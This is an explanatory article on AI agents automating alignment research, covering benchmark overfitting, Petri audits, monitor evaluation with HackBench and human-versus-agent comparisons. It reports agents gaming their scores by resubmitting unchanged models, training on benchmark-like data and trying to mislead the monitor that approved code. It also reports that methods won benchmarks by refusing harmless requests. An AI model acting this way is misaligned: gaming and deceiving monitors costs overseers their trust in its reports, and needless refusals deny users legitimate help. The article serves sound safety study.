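The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin flip, this would happen about once in a thousand studies. So at least part of the improvement carries over to new data. But beating an untrained model is much easier than closing 82% of a gap, and the percentages in the table apply only to the benchmarks that the agents optimised.

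The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the researchers moved from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to a nine-billion-parameter one. For power seeking, they moved from a Llama model to another company's model, Phi, with 4.7 times as many parameters.

In the Petri audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new situations meant to provoke the misbehaviour and talked to the model for one, three or five turns. It also scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods scored safer than the untrained model for almost every kind of misbehaviour and conversation length.

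In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether methods that ranked higher on the leaderboard also got better audit results. They chose four methods for deception and four for prompt injection, ranging from the bottom of the leaderboard to the top, and ran 100 audits on each.

| Model | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
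| Method about a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the bottom half of the leaderboard. The winner did no better on deception in the audit than a method from the middle. The method near the bottom scored positively on every visible benchmark, but it made the model more deceptive in the audit than it had been before training.

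This is consistent with agents first finding real improvements and then spending the rest of their time on changes that raise only the benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues mention this possibility but don't treat it as established. The small target models may instead have reached the safest behaviour they are capable of, or progress may have continued too slowly to detect with four methods. The experiment also covers only two of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. Still, it suggests that later gains in score deserve less trust than earlier ones.

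### Optimising a single benchmark

The clearest failures came when agents had only one benchmark to optimise. One team worked on a single prompt injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap. Its method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on two other prompt injection benchmarks that the team had not used.

Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three benchmarks that the team had not used. On average, the winners' scores on these benchmarks were within three percentage points of the untrained model's.

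The experiment also shows that a model can score well on a single safety benchmark by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. On HarmBench, methods that the researchers rejected for making the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

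Anyone looking only at the benchmark score would have chosen the methods that refused too much. The researchers detected this side effect with a separate check designed for it, which they had to think of beforehand.

Chen and colleagues recommend optimising for as many benchmarks as possible. Their evidence supports this, but even three to five benchmarks may share a flaw that the geometric mean can't reveal. For instance, all the jailbreak benchmarks give some credit for indiscriminate refusal.

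### When the audit becomes the target

In the main experiment, Petri could serve as a test because no agent had optimised for it. In three further runs, Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a similar audit. Two of these runs used larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, trying to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once.

On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted entry scored 21.6 out of 100. Another entry scored 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected entries, 69 failed this check.

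The accepted winner only just passed the check for excessive refusal. The evaluator rejected a model if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 1.024, and the winner's lower end was 1.024. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed by 0.001. When agents try hundreds of methods and more refusal brings a higher score, the winner will tend to refuse almost as much as the check allows. Measurement noise can then decide which entries pass, so a check with a fixed limit needs the same caution as a score.

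In the third run, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a production-scale model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is much more encouraging than the April trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which found no clear improvement. But the 65% is the best score from many attempts, measured on the same audit that guided the search, so it isn't a held-out result. Chen and colleagues also warn that the result covers only ten kinds of misbehaviour and is little evidence about alignment in general.

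### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Participants had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The best agent method beat the best human idea in all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues write that the agents' figure, the best of about 150, is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations", but they don't report how large that bias is.

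The check on general abilities made the comparison even less equal, because agents could try a gentler version of a method that failed, an option the human researchers didn't have. For three of the seven kinds of misbehaviour, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues see the result of the comparison as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine.

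### Thirty-nine cases of cheating

After the runs, AI monitors searched the full record of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating. The records were too long to read in one go, so the monitoring program split each into chunks, rated how suspicious each chunk was from 1 to 5, and combined summaries of the chunks. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each suspicious record in full. An attempt to cheat counted as cheating even if it failed.

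The monitors found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or attempts to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some cases belong to more than one category.

Submitting the same model twice is simpler than trying new random seeds, because the model doesn't change. It can work because some of the benchmarks use a language model as judge, and its verdicts may vary. An evaluator could block the simplest version by recognising a model it had already scored and returning the old result. But an agent could get round this by changing the model slightly, so a better remedy is to score the leading entries several more times and rank them by the average of the new scores.

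Only one case of cheating reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. This account is much fuller than the April study's.

The 2.4% is a minimum because it includes only the cases the monitors caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that they caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. It warns that future models may not do this. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

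### How well monitors find hacks

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on known reward hacks. Its benchmark, HackBench, published in October 2026 by a team at Meta and several universities, contains 169 records of AI agents doing machine learning research, each with at least one reward hack. In 41 records, the agent hacked on its own. In the other 128, the researchers used a language model to insert a hack into a real record and adjust the later output to match.

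A monitor has to identify the exact commands that carried out the hack. The median record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, of which only one is part of a hack. The score, F1, combines precision, the share of the monitor's accusations that are right, with recall, the share of the hacking commands that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Li and colleagues calculated this for each record and averaged the results. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the eight models, with 64.9 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8, which confirmed the cheating cases in the August study, scored 52.5, with an average recall of 54.6%.

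The 45% figure doesn't show that the August monitors missed that share of the cheating, because they only had to notice that a record contained cheating somewhere, which is easier than naming every command. They also read each record in chunks, and the agents often explained what they were doing. Many of the HackBench hacks sit in the middle of otherwise honest work, so the surrounding reasoning may give less warning of them.

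HackBench may be too easy in some ways. A language model first selected the records in which agents appeared to have hacked on their own, so the benchmark leaves out any hack that this model missed. Because every record contains a hack, the results also don't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an agent that hadn't hacked.

One of the 13 research tasks in HackBench is weak-to-strong training, based on the code that Wen and colleagues released after the April study. Li and colleagues don't report a separate score for it, but they found in early experiments that agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited hacking. The agents in the August study had such instructions, which may help explain the low count.

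Even if the monitors missed half of the hacks, the true rate would be only about 5%. But a low overall rate doesn't show that the winning methods are free of hacks, and unnoticed hacks are most likely to be among them. The ten reported methods would be worth checking by hand, which would take far less time than reviewing all 1,601.

### Research that benchmarks can't check

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the greatest danger comes from research tasks that have no clear measure of success and that humans systematically misjudge. One such task, unlike writing an experiment's code, is judging whether an experiment on a small model provides any evidence about a much more capable one. They worry that automated researchers could produce a convincing but mistaken case that a new model is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

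Chen and colleagues cite this argument and say their problem is safer to automate, because evaluations chosen in advance determine whether a method works. That is true of the scoring, but people still had to choose the benchmarks and decide what a good score means for a model in real use, and Bowkis and colleagues count that among the hardest tasks to supervise. The team that closed 70.9% of the gap on one prompt injection benchmark had a precise, automatically measured result, but its method was nearly useless on other tests of the same problem.

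Bowkis and colleagues also stress the difficulty of combining evidence from sources that may share the same mistakes. Suppose three checks each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases, but if they make the same mistakes, this could rise to once in ten.

In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, looked for cheating and carried out the audit. These models may share weaknesses, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be. The hidden benchmarks help, since several of them score answers by fixed rules or come from other research groups. An audit by another company's model would be a fairly cheap addition.

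Bowkis and colleagues also expect that agents will eventually design measures like PGR themselves. A flaw in such a measure could then affect all the research that relies on it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They add that the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and that the 28 human researchers may not represent the best in the field, who might have more time and stronger incentives.

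The approach also needs an existing benchmark, and some kinds of misbehaviour are too new or too rare to have one. Others may appear only in tasks that take an AI agent several days, so trying 150 methods in a 48-hour search would be impractical.
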